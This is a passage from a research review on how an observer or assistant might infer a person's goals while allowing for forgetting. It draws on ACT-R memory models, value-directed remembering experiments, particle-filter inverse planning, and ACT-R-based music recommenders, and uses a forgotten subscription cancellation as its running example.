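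A compression model needs a definition of error, but nobody knows when a memory is stored which errors will matter later. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes memory as repeated summarising and suggests that rules of thumb guide what it keeps. These include recency, recurrence, and a connection to unfinished work or an unmet goal. The last of these would favour keeping the cancellation.

*What should we forget?* (2025) proposes instead that memory should discard what continuing experience can reconstruct and protect what it can't. The user can look up her renewal date on the account page, but her decision to cancel exists only in her head. By this criterion, the decision deserves more protection than the date even if she retrieves the date more often, whereas a theory based on frequency predicts the reverse. The paper suggests using this contrast to test the two accounts, and the experiment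 would be useful to anyone trying to infer intentions.

In *Deciding to Remember*, Suchow and Griffiths ask which item in working memory a person should refresh at each moment. They treat this as a *Markov decision process*, a problem in which each choice affects the situation the person faces at the next one. The best policy maximizes expected performance on the task at hand. If the Monday user rehearses the cancellation while she is on the phone, she may forget what her colleague has just said. If he is waiting for an answer, the best policy may be to let herself forget the cancellation, even though she cares about it more than the call.

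Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, model the decision to keep searching for a memory or give up. In their model, progress towards recalling something accumulates at an uneven rate, faster for stronger memories, until it reaches a threshold and the memory comes to mind. The person doesn't know how strong the memory is, but estimates it from her progress so far. She chooses when to stop so as to maximise

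P(recall) × U − γ × expected remaining search time

where U is the value of recalling the memory and γ is the cost of each unit of time. The model predicts that people will recall strong memories quickly. It also predicts that when they fail, they will have spent longer on the stronger memories, because a very weak one soon reveals itself as hopeless.

To test this, Callaway and colleagues had 506 people learn 40 pairs of pictures and words. The researchers tested each pair twice to find out how well each person knew it, then held a final round in which people could skip a word without penalty and earned more for answering or skipping quickly. Both predictions held, and the model's numerical fit was moderate. In a second experiment, people could choose which of two words to search their memory for, and they concentrated on the one they knew better. So people seem to direct their searches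 sensibly once they are searching.

Reading provides similar evidence. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) compares several simulated readers with people's eye movements and comprehension under different time limits. The simulated reader that matched people best had a limited memory and took the long-term value of information into account. One that stored everything it read matched people less closely.

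### Do people remember what is worth more?

Psychologists study *value-directed remembering* by attaching points or money to the items on a list. People usually recall more of the valuable items, but Deborah Talmi and colleagues found an exception in 2021. They showed 29 young adults lists of 16 pictures, some worth £1 if recalled and others worth 10 pence. People remembered more of the £1 pictures when a list contained both kinds, but when all the pictures in a list had the same value, they did no better on the £1 lists than on the 10-pence lists. Follow-up studies have replicated this result.

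*A Metacognitive Model of Memory Encoding Modulated by Rewards* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) explains the exception with a limited supply of mental resources that runs down as people study each item and takes time to recover. Its simulated learner chooses what share to spend on each item to maximise the total Σ p_i × r_i, where p_i is the probability of later recalling item i and r_i is its reward. The learner benefits from saving resources for the valuable items in a mixed list, but when every item is worth £1, there are no lower-value items to take resources from.

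They then looked for signs of this competition in an existing dataset, in which people studied lists of 20 words, each worth between one and ten points. Each extra point raised a word's chance of recall by about 6 percentage points and lowered the next word's by about 1.2, but had no statistically significant effect on the word before. These figures come from the half of the 72 participants who responded most strongly to value, so the effect on a word's own recall would be smaller for the average person.

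In a new, preregistered experiment, Ma and Zhang told people beforehand which half of a six-word list would be worth more. This time, people remembered the first half less well when the second half was worth more, as the model predicts if people save memory resources for later words. The exclusion rules left only 71 of the 125 recruits, but the experiment tested a specific prediction that could have failed.

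These results make forgetting a poor guide to what people value. Suppose a person remembers 60% of the tasks she values highly and 30% of the rest, and half of her tasks are in each group. When she forgets one, the probability that she valued it highly falls from 50% to 36%, which is only weak evidence that she valued it less. If she remembers no more on a day full of important tasks than on a day of trivial ones, as the single-value lists suggest, then forgetting something on one of those days is no evidence of how much it mattered. Some philosophers hold that forgetting reveals what a person cares about, and these results count against that view.

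### Important intentions

In the list experiments, people are asked to recall things, but they have to remember an intention without being asked. Experiments on whether importance helps this kind of memory, called prospective memory, have had mixed results. In a 2001 paper, Matthias Kliegel and colleagues told some participants that the intended action mattered more than the task they would be doing in the meantime, and told others the opposite. Stressing the intended action helped people remember to act at particular times, which required them to keep checking a clock, but it did not help them remember to act when a particular cue appeared. Later experiments by Kliegel and colleagues found that importance can also help with cues if people have to watch actively for them.

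Importance therefore seems to work largely by making people monitor for the right moment. Monitoring takes attention, which people can sustain for the length of an experiment but probably not for a week. Higher stakes might help the Monday user more by prompting her to write herself a note on Monday than by making her more likely to remember on Thursday.

*Toward a formal theory of proactivity* models a related decision in a laboratory task where the right response to a second letter depends on the letter before it. When the second letter appears, the simulated person weighs the benefit of recalling the first against the effort, and uses the softmax rule to choose whether to recall it. Raising the benefit makes recall more likely, but only because the second letter prompts the decision, and the user has no such prompt on an ordinary Wednesday.

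### Could any forgetting look optimal?

Critics can object that cost is too flexible. Whenever someone forgets something valuable, a modeller can say that the cost of remembering it was greater than its value, so no lapse could count against the theory. In a related complaint, Herbert Simon argued that the predictions in Anderson's early work came from auxiliary assumptions about the environment.

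Anderson and Schooler answered by measuring the environment directly. Their records show, without any assumptions about memory, that need declines as a power function. But the records don't measure G or C, so they can't show that people stop searching at the right point.

Ma and Zhang justify their learner's limits more convincingly, because they took the four numbers that describe those limits from earlier research and did not adjust them to fit the results. Callaway and colleagues fitted the penalty for search to the data, together with five other parameters, so their model's match to the data is weaker evidence. Still, a single penalty had to account for how often people recalled a word, how often they gave up and how long they took, both for words they knew well and for words they barely knew.

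People also sometimes manage their memories badly. *Responsible remembering* warns that learners who rely on a misleading cue, such as type size instead of the value of the information, may use their study time poorly. In *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026) had people choose which of 60 words to study again, and found that they combined two cues only to a limited extent. Such findings show that optimal models can be wrong. A modeller could make them fit by adding a penalty for attending to a second cue, but the objection would then apply in full unless someone had measured that penalty separately.

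No one has measured how much effort it takes the Monday user to keep a cancellation in mind for a week. An observer who can assume any amount of effort can explain her inactivity equally well whether or not she wants to cancel.

### When the stakes rise

Suppose the streaming service moves her from monthly to annual billing, so forgetting will cost her ten times as much. She thinks about the subscription no more often than before, and no new cue appears. The theories make different predictions about whether she is now more likely to remember.

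In standard ACT-R, the stakes don't affect activation, so her chance of retrieving the intention without a cue an hour into the interruption stays at 0.04. Higher stakes can help only by making her think about cancelling more often. One extra thought half an hour earlier would raise the probability to 0.08.

Under Anderson's stopping rule, a larger gain justifies a longer search. If activation is literally the logarithm of need-odds, the retrieval threshold is the point at which p × G equals C, so

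τ = ln(C / (G − C))

The threshold of −1.5 in the example corresponds to a gain about 5.5 times the cost. Multiplying the gain by ten lowers the threshold to about −4.0 and raises the probability of retrieval to 0.85.

A third possibility is to add a term for a memory's value to its activation. Stocco and colleagues describe such a proposal, which Smith and colleagues developed to explain why people remember emotional events well. If a memory's availability should depend on its need-odds multiplied by its value, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so multiplying the value by ten adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the activation.

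| Theory | Effect of a tenfold stake | Probability of retrieval | Time to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT-R | None without extra rehearsal | 0.04 | Unchanged |
| Anderson's stopping rule | Lowers the threshold by 2.5 | 0.85 | Unchanged |
| ACT-R with a value term | Raises activation by 2.3 | 0.80 | One tenth as long |

The last two make similar predictions about whether she remembers, but an experiment could distinguish them by measuring how quickly she remembers. Talmi's single-value lists are already evidence against a value term that works regardless of what else is in memory, because such a term predicts better recall of the £1 lists, which did not occur. They are weaker evidence against the stopping rule, because people had three minutes to recall each list and little reason to stop searching early.

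In Ma and Zhang's model, when she learns of the higher price also matters. If she knew on Monday and had nothing equally pressing to remember, the higher price could strengthen the intention. If she found out on Thursday, it would be too late to change how well she had stored the intention on Monday, although the news might remind her of it.

The choice of theory changes what an observer should conclude when a subscriber doesn't cancel. Suppose a subscriber who wants to cancel makes one retrieval attempt and cancels if it succeeds. Under standard ACT-R, inaction multiplies the odds that she wants to keep the subscription by only 1.04. Adding the value term raises that factor to about five.

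## How can goals and memory limits be inferred together?

The Monday user hasn't returned to the cancellation page for a week. Suppose an observer estimated from her clicks on Monday that she wanted to cancel with probability 0.7. If she wants to cancel and remembers, she returns within the week with probability 0.9. If she wants to keep the subscription, she returns with probability 0.05, perhaps to check that she didn't cancel it by accident.

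An observer who assumes perfect memory compares two explanations. The probability that she wanted to cancel but stayed away is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that she wanted to keep the subscription and stayed away is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The first is about 20% of the total, so the observer concludes that she probably wants to keep the subscription.

A second observer assumes a 0.6 chance that she forgot, in which case she certainly stays away. The probability that she wanted to cancel and stayed away is then 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.448, which is 61% of the new total.

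| Explanation | Observer who assumes perfect memory | Observer who allows for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cancel and remembers | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Wants to cancel and has forgotten | 0 | 0.57 |
| Wants to keep the subscription | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The evidence that she wants to cancel still comes only from her clicks. Allowing for forgetting gives the second observer no extra evidence of that wish, but it stops her absence from counting against it. Even an observer who was certain that she would forget would put the probability at 0.71, almost the same as on Monday.

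The answer also depends heavily on the 0.6 chance that she forgets. If that chance is above about 0.34, she more likely wants to cancel the subscription, and if it is lower, she more likely wants to keep it. An observer therefore has to estimate how forgetful she is as well as what she wants.

### One posterior for wish and memory

Suppose the observer knows only that half of all users would forget a task like this with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the probability that she wants to cancel is still 0.61. But the observer can now work out a *joint posterior*, which gives the probability of each combination of wish and memory bound:

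| | Forgets with probability 0.9 | Forgets with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to cancel | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Wants to keep | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Her absence raises the probability that she is one of the forgetful users from 0.5 to 0.63. The two unknowns are also now linked, because the probability that she wants to cancel is 0.69 if she is forgetful and 0.48 if she isn't.

Because of this link, other parts of her interaction trace can help, since her memory bound affects everything she does, not just how she handles the subscription. Suppose she usually returns to interrupted forms the same evening, so before considering the subscription, the observer puts the probability that she is forgetful at only 0.2. After considering it, the observer puts the probability that she wants to cancel at 0.54, compared with 0.66 if the observer had started from 0.8.

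The observer must also track what she remembers now. Suppose a second week passes without a visit. If her memory is perfect, the probability that she wants to cancel falls from 0.20 to about 0.03. If she has a 0.6 chance of having forgotten on Monday, and nothing has reminded her since, that probability stays at 0.61. An observer who treated each week's forgetting as independent would wrongly lower it to 0.51.

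In general, the joint posterior is

P(g, θ, m_1…m_t given a_1…a_t) ∝ P(g) × P(θ) × Π [P(m_k given m_(k−1), o_k, θ) × P(a_k given m_k, g, θ)]

Here g is the goal, θ is the memory bound, and m_k is what the person remembers at step k. She sees o_k and then does a_k. Π is the product over all steps. The first term in the brackets describes how memory changes, and the second describes how she chooses given what she remembers. To find the probability of a goal, the observer sums the posterior over every memory bound and every sequence of memories.

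That sum is easy to compute when the observer only needs to infer whether the person still remembers one intention. It is much harder when the person's choices depend on everything she has seen and done. If each of 100 past events is either intact in memory or lost, her memory has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, and false memories would add more. For each state, the observer has to work out what she would believe and what she would then do.

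### Sensible actions from faulty memories

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) developed a way to approximate part of this posterior in *More than Irrational*. They build on *computational rationality*, the theory that people choose the best actions they can within the limits of their minds. In their example, someone who misremembers where she last had her phone looks for it in places that seem irrelevant but are sensible given what she remembers.

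Their simulated user goes through the same sequence at every step:

1. She adds what she has just seen and done to her memory, and some of what is there may then change or disappear. In symbols, h_t is drawn from f_θ(h_(t−1), o_t, a_(t−1)), where h_t is her remembered history and f_θ is a rule for forgetting whose severity depends on θ.
2. She works out what is probably true, treating her remembered history as accurate. Her belief in each possible state of the world s is b_t(s) = P(s given h_t).
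3. She chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(τ × Q(b_t, a; θ)). Q is the total reward she can expect after action a, given her belief, and τ plays the same role as α in the noisily rational rule.

At each step, the model recalculates the user's belief from her whole remembered history, because an old memory can change after she has used it to form a belief. For example, if the Monday user forgets that a confirmation page was still waiting, she may come to believe that she has already cancelled. Most models of belief instead update the previous belief with each new observation, then no longer use that observation, so they can't account for later changes in how it is remembered.

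The test was a *T-maze*, a classic task for studying working memory. The simulated user starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom and two arms at the top. The room contains an object, such as a ball, and she earns a reward for reaching the arm with the same object. The reward is larger if she gets there sooner. She can see only the squares around her, so she has to look in the room and then remember what was there. At every step, she forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ.

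When θ is 0, she takes one step down, sees the object and heads straight for the correct arm. At 0.4, she collects several sightings before leaving, because she would have only an 8% chance of still remembering a single sighting after five steps. At 0.7, she forgets the object on her way up and goes back to check. At 1, she picks an arm at random without visiting the room, since she would immediately forget anything she saw there.

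Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to find the best behaviour separately for each of eleven values of θ. The simulated users with imperfect memory take longer routes or guess because that is the best they can do with the memory they have.

### Finding the memory bound

To work backward from a user's actions, an observer needs the joint posterior over θ and the user's remembered history. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to find it exactly grows as |S|^t × t!, where |S| is the number of possible states of the maze and t is the number of steps. With only ten states and ten steps, that is about 4 × 10^16.

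They approximate it with a *nested particle filter*. A particle is one guess about something hidden, with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the user's actions so far. The outer particles are guesses about θ. Each has its own group of inner particles, which are guesses about what the user remembers and can be thought of as simulated users with that value of θ. The algorithm works as follows:

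1. Choose candidate values of θ and create a group of simulated users for each.
2. Give every simulated user the real user's latest observation, and let each one forget at random according to her θ.
3. Work out what each simulated user now believes.
4. Calculate the probability that each would take the action that the real user took.
5. Multiply each simulated user's weight by that probability, and multiply the weight of each θ by the weighted average for its group.
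6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and return to the second step when the real user acts again.

Suppose the real user is halfway up the hallway when she turns back towards the room. A simulated user would turn back with probability 0.02 if she remembers the object and 0.8 if she has forgotten it. If one in ten simulated users has forgotten in the group with θ at 0.1, and seven in ten have in the group with θ at 0.7, the average probability of turning back is 0.098 in the first group and 0.566 in the second. Seeing the real user turn back therefore multiplies the odds that θ is 0.7 rather than 0.1 by nearly six. It also suggests that she has forgotten the object whichever value is right, because even if θ is 0.1, the probability that she has forgotten rises from 0.1 to 0.82.

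The computation the filter needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps, states and particles, so it can run while the user is still acting. Zhu and colleagues tested it on simulated users with values of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, or roughly ten attempts at the maze, the average error in its estimate of θ was 0.0087, compared with about 0.27 for guessing 0.5 for every user. The error was 90% below its first-step level by step 45 and 95% below it by step 78.

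For a user whose true memory bound was 0.4, the filter at first divided most of the probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Different memory bounds can lead to similar actions, and the filter needed more observations to settle on 0.4. In the noisiest condition Zhu and colleagues report, where users chose more randomly, the estimates improved more slowly and the final error was larger.

### The goal was never in doubt

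These results show that the filter works when its assumptions are true. The same equations generated the users' behaviour and the filter's predictions, and each user's true θ was always one of the candidates. The filter also had an accurate model of the maze and received everything the user saw. An interaction trace, however, might show that a page was open on someone's screen, but it usually doesn't show whether she read it.

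The rule for forgetting was also very simple, with a constant chance of loss at each step. This produces exponential decay, but averaged data on human recall tend not to fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is probably too simple for realistic users. But their framework accepts other rules, so researchers could use ACT-R's activation equations for f_θ, with a person's speed of forgetting as θ.

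Another assumption is that users adapt perfectly to their own forgetfulness. Someone with θ at 0.7 who believes she has an excellent memory would glance into the room once and leave, like a user with θ at 0. The filter would underestimate her forgetfulness until she got lost. Similarly, the Monday user might not write herself a note because she is sure she'll remember.

The most important limitation for inferring wishes is that every simulated user had the same goal, and the filter was given the correct reward from the start. It recovered how forgetful users were and what they believed, but did not infer what they wanted. The same is true of an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. In the subscription example, their method would be told that the user wants to cancel and would infer only how forgetful she is.

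Suppose a user ignores the room and goes straight to the left arm. With the reward fixed, the filter should attribute this to a very poor memory. If her goal were unknown, she might simply like the left arm. Ten attempts would help tell these explanations apart, because someone who was guessing would have only about a one in a thousand chance of going left every time. The subscription example is more like a single attempt, so the explanations are harder to tell apart there.

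Adding the goal to the filter would be fairly simple in principle. Each particle would carry a goal as well as a memory bound, and the observer would have to compute the best behaviour for every combination of the two. Eleven memory bounds and two goals would require 22 sets of behaviour instead of eleven. A real assistant would face far more possible goals, and the user's actual goal might not be among those it considers.

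### Inferring goals from people with other limits

Earlier inverse planners infer unknown goals, but from people with limitations other than memory. In the overlapping field of plan recognition, *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003) describes a probabilistic method for detecting that someone has abandoned a goal. This addresses half of the problem with the subscription, because an observer who detects that the user has stopped working on the cancellation still has to decide whether she has also stopped wanting it.

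The program that Evans and colleagues used to infer preferences despite temptation also allows for false beliefs. In one example, a character takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the vegetarian café. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The program compares combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. A strong liking for noodles helps explain the route only if she also believed the shop was open. When 40 people wrote their own explanations of the route, they favoured false beliefs and preferences over temptation.

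Characters in this model can start out ignorant, but they never forget what they learn. A character who found the noodle shop closed on Monday wouldn't walk there again on Friday believing it was open. To explain such a trip as forgetting, the model would need beliefs that fade between visits. To explain why someone forgot to cancel something she wanted to cancel, it would also need to let a preference stop affecting her choices while she still has it.

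Evans and colleagues distinguish *naive* characters, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from *sophisticated* ones, who foresee this and take a longer route to avoid the temptation. In these terms, all the users in the T-maze are sophisticated about forgetting. A model of real people would also need naive users, who never write reminders because they don't expect to forget.

*Inverse rational control* infers what an agent wants along with its mistaken assumptions about how the world works. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies this to a foraging task in which the agent must keep track of past rewards. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon and colleagues extended it to continuous states and actions, and recovered both the rewards and the assumptions of a simulated agent. The method infers the reward, which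 Zhu and colleagues take as given. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, Kwon and colleagues assume perfect memory. Mistaken assumptions can resemble forgetting, since an animal that thinks food moves often will pay little attention to where it saw food long ago. A method that allows only for wrong assumptions might therefore attribute forgetting to a belief that the world changes quickly.

### Limited planning

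*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who can't plan all the way to their goal. The simulated person explores possible moves until she reaches a randomly varying limit. She then follows a partial plan towards a promising position and plans again when she runs out of steps or something unexpected happens. The observer uses a particle filter in which each particle contains a possible goal and plan. The observer extends a plan only when the person's actions reach the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

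Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with two versions of the noisily rational rule. One sampled states of the problem at random when working out the best actions. The other had advance access to the records it would be used to explain, which would be impossible in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first from three quarters of a record.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Noisily rational | Noisily rational with advance access |
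|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting gems behind doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The main advantage of limited planning here is efficiency. On the gem task, it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the ordinary noisily rational method. The large gaps on the last three tasks don't show that limited planning is the better account of behaviour. The ordinary noisily rational method did no better than chance on the gem task because it failed to finish its calculations. With advance access, the noisily rational rule did better than limited planning on all four tasks at this stage. The records also came from simulated agents, many of which used the limited planner.

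In a pilot study with eight participants, the limited-planning method's inferences about a character's goal had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgments, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational method with advance access. When five other people performed the tasks themselves, the limited-planning method ranked their true goal first 79% of the time with gems and 73% with blocks. These results are encouraging, but the samples were very small, and the people performing the tasks had a goal in mind throughout.

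Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should understand how people fail and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired." Their model doesn't yet handle failures caused by forgetting. The simulated person draws one goal at the start, keeps it throughout and remembers her current plan perfectly. If a phone call interrupted her, she would continue from the same place afterwards, as older theories with a goal stack predicted. To cover the subscription example, the model would have to let her forget her goal as well as her plan, since someone who forgets only her plan will make another.

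The later model by Alanqary and colleagues comes closer because it lets goals change by mistake. The version that best fit human judgments on the spelling task had a 0.2 chance at each step of switching between the right word and a misspelling, so a mistaken goal lasted five steps on average. Without these goal errors, the model matched people's judgments less well on clips that contained misspellings. This suggests that observers distinguish the goal someone has from the one she is acting on.

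A simple way to add forgetting would be to let a goal change to "no goal." ACT-R's probability of retrieval, which depends on delay and cues, could then replace the fixed chance of switching.

### Inferring the limit as well as the goal

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's limit as an *inference budget*, meaning how long she thinks before acting. They model her thinking with *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. For example, a chess program can recommend a move after looking at 10 positions or 10,000. One long run shows what a person would do with every smaller budget, so testing all of them takes no more computation than testing the largest. The observer then looks for the combination of rewards and budgets that best explains her actions.

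Their first experiment is the closest of these studies to inferring goals and memory limits together. Five simulated agents walked through mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents had the same preferences but looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred both the rewards and these look-ahead budgets, then predicted moves in situations it had not seen. It predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for the noisily rational rule.

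The method recovered the agents' budgets, or how far they looked ahead, almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues conclude that its wrong predictions probably came from errors in the inferred rewards, although the agents also chose partly at random, so no method could have predicted every move. If that conclusion is right, the method inferred the agents' budgets better than their goals. A similar result for memory would be disappointing, because an assistant needs to estimate how forgetful someone is mainly in order to infer what she wants.

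The advantage was much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it estimated budgets by players' skill, compared with 83.9% for the noisily rational rule. When it estimated budgets by the difficulty of the game, it did slightly worse than the rule, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for an existing method that also accounts for differences between players.

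The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. In MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper*, Jacob says he was most struck by how easy the budgets were to interpret. The pattern is evidence that researchers can recover a meaningful limit from ordinary behaviour. But in chess the goal was known to be winning, so the experiment doesn't show that they can infer a person's goal and limit together.

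An inference budget is also a poor substitute for a memory bound. Forgetting something on Monday affects what a person can do on Tuesday, but the model draws a new budget at each step, so thinking too little on Monday has no such effect. A budget could describe how long a person searches her memory before giving up, but she may never start searching. The model would need a memory that persists between steps, and cues that sometimes prompt her to use it.

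### Recent methods

No published method seems to infer both an unknown goal and a person's memory bound from her actions. Several recent methods provide some of the components needed to do so.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a joint posterior over an agent's goal and its changing beliefs. If those beliefs depended on a fallible record of the past, with a parameter for how quickly the record decays, the posterior would cover goals and memory. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model by proposing which mental states might explain someone's behaviour and then adjusting the proposal. Such a system could in principle add forgetting when a simpler explanation fails, if forgetting were among its options.

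*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a goal as a short computer program that can specify subgoals and their order, so researchers don't have to list every possible goal beforehand. It also allows for imperfect planning, both in choosing tasks and in carrying out movements. To cover forgetting, it would need to allow for people who plan well but forget part of the plan before they finish carrying it out.

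A model of attention may be the most useful one for separating goals from memory limits. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns what a person values from her demonstrations, but she may overlook some of the things she cares about. The robot therefore asks for more demonstrations and tells her what to attend to. It assumes that her values are the same in both sets of demonstrations but that her attention differs. It treats the later demonstrations as strong evidence about the things she was told to consider and weak evidence about the rest.

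The same structure would suit a forgotten intention. An observer could assume that the Monday user's wish stays the same when a billing email arrives, but that she becomes more likely to have it in mind. Her inactivity would then be weak evidence against the wish before the email and stronger evidence afterwards, if she was likely to have read it.

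## Do memory models improve predictions from real computer use?

Researchers have tested most inverse planners on simulated agents and simple games. With records of real computer use, a memory model could improve predictions of a person's next action, estimates of her abilities, or inferences about her goals, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a program might correctly predict that the Monday user will open the streaming service tonight, because she does so most evenings, but fail to infer whether she wants to cancel it.

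Memory models have slightly improved predictions of users' actions, and they help explain how people search menus. But two recent systems that infer users' goals from what is on their screens do not model what users forget.

### Songs people play again

People often return to things they have used before, so designers of recommender systems have borrowed equations from memory research. Kowald (2024) reports in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* that algorithms based on human memory can outperform related methods at recommending music and tags (the labels people attach to online content).

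*Predicting Music Relistening Behavior Using the ACT-R Framework* (Reiter-Haas, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed breakdown of what ACT-R contributes. The study used 1.7 million plays by 150 users of the music site Last.fm, and about two thirds of the plays were repeats of an earlier song. After each play, the program ranked the songs from the user's past week to predict the rest of the listening session. It made as many predictions as there were different songs left in the session, and its score was the share it got right.

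The researchers adapted several parts of ACT-R:

- **Base-level activation** favours songs that the user has played recently or often.
- **Spreading activation** favours songs that tend to appear in the same sessions as the song she has just played.
- **Valuation** learns how rewarding each song has been. In the version that worked best, it simply ranks songs by number of plays.
- **Partial matching** favours songs with similar tags.

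The decay rate d determines how much recency counts relative to frequency in base-level activation. Suppose a user played a new song once, an hour ago, and an old favourite ten times, two days ago. If d is 0, only the number of plays matters, and the favourite scores ten times as high as the new song. At ACT-R's default of 0.5, it scores 1.4 times as high. At 0.86, the value Reiter-Haas and colleagues fitted to replays within a week, the favourite scores about a third as high.

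| Method | Correct for rest of session | Correct for next song |
|---|---|---|
| Most recently played songs | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| Play counts (valuation) | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| Base-level activation, d = 0.5 | 10.4% | 2.5% |
| Spreading activation | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Spreading activation and play counts | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Base-level, spreading and play counts | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| Songs that usually follow this one | 3.8% | 15.9% |

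When predicting the rest of the session, the best combination beat a list of recent songs by about one percentage point. ACT-R's equation for forgetting added only 0.1 points to the 11.0% that spreading activation and play counts reached together. Partial matching did no better than choosing at random from the user's history.

At predicting only the next song, the ACT-R combination did worse than the list of recent songs, and both did much worse than a record of which songs usually follow each other. One likely reason is that people often play albums and playlists in order, so they don't have to remember what comes next.

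An engineer could have built all the useful components without a theory of memory, by tracking how recently and how often a user had played each song, and which other songs they had played with it. But ACT-R does supply a good formula for combining recency and frequency, and its default decay rate, which was set without music streaming data, was a modest success for the theory. That rate scored 10.4%, almost the same as the 10.5% for a rate fitted to a week of listening and better than the 9.9% for a rate fitted to the whole year.

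Even that success may only reflect how people's demand for a song fades, whether or not they still remember it. The fitted exponent of 0.86 is close to the 0.73 to 0.83 that Anderson and Schooler found for how the need for information declines.

The program also has no retrieval threshold, so it ranks songs without predicting whether a listener has forgotten one. She may stop playing a song because she has tired of it or because she has forgotten it. The song's base-level activation falls at the same rate in both cases, so the program becomes less likely to recommend it even if she would love to hear it again. An assistant that treated the abandoned cancellation this way would stop bringing it up, whether the user had forgotten it or decided against it.

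### ACT-R inside a neural network

*Transformers Meet ACT-R* (Tran, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2024) combines these components with a transformer, a neural network that learns how much attention to give each part of a sequence. The resulting system, PISA, represents a listening session as a weighted average of its songs, using ACT-R activations to set the weights. It then uses a user's past sessions to predict ten songs from the next one. Unlike the 2021 system, it can recommend songs the user has never played.

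The researchers compared PISA with ten other methods on Last.fm data and on a much larger dataset of over 700 million plays by 3.4 million French users of the streaming service Deezer.

| Share of songs correctly predicted | Last.fm | Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 11.8% | 10.4% |
| Best other method | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| The user's ten most-played songs | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Transformer that does not model repeats | 5.2% | 5.9% |

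On Last.fm, the best method other than PISA was the 2021 ACT-R system. On Deezer, it was a method based on how often the user and similar users had played each song, which came within a percentage point of PISA.

PISA's advantage was clearest on songs that were new to the user, which they could not have been remembering. On Deezer it predicted 4.5% of these, compared with 2.6% for the next best method. On songs that Last.fm users had already played, the 2021 system did better than PISA (15.8% to 12.2%), but it had the advantage of recommending only songs of that kind.

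Tran and colleagues suggest that ACT-R helps PISA concentrate on the songs that best represent a user's taste. This is plausible, but they don't report how PISA performs without ACT-R. Comparing PISA with the plain transformer doesn't isolate ACT-R's effect, because the transformer also represents sessions and users differently. After training, base-level activation consistently had the most weight in PISA and partial matching had none. This suggests that the useful information is again largely recency, frequency and which songs people play together.

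### Estimating memory from menu clicks

Music recommenders use the same decay rate for everyone. In *Inverse Modeling of Complex Interactive Behavior with ABC*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) instead tried to infer how well people remembered a menu from how long they took to use it.

In the experiment that produced the data, 21 participants saw a label and then had to find it in a menu of eight items as quickly as possible. They used the same menus repeatedly, so they could learn where the items were. About one time in ten, the item was missing from the menu and they had to say so.

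The researchers modelled this with a simulated user that decides where to look next and when to stop. It gains 10,000 points for a correct response, loses 10,000 for an error and loses one for each millisecond it takes. Its best strategy depends on its abilities, such as how quickly it reads and whether it remembers the menu.

Nobody can write down a simple formula for the probability of a given selection time in this model. *Approximate Bayesian computation*, or ABC, gets around the problem by simulation:

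1. Set a prior over the user's possible abilities.
2. Choose one set of abilities to try.
3. Train a simulated user with those abilities until she has learned a good strategy. Here, this took 20 million practice attempts.
4. Simulate her selection times and measure how far they are from the real ones.
5. Use the results so far to estimate which other abilities might give a closer match, and try those next.
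6. Combine the closeness of each match with the prior to approximate the posterior.

The fifth step matters because each simulation is slow. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the mismatch for abilities they had not yet tried, so they did not have to search every combination.

The researchers first estimated how long a person looks at each item. An earlier version of the model used 400 milliseconds, taken from the literature, and predicted an average selection time of 1.49 seconds. The real average was 0.92 seconds. Using ABC, the researchers inferred a viewing time of 244 milliseconds, which lowered the predicted average to 0.93 seconds.

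That close match hid a serious error. When an item was missing, the simulated user checked almost the whole menu and so took several times as long as real people, some of whom decided after one look that the item wasn't there. The researchers suspected that these participants had memorised the menu, so they gave the simulated user some probability of recalling all of it at first glance.

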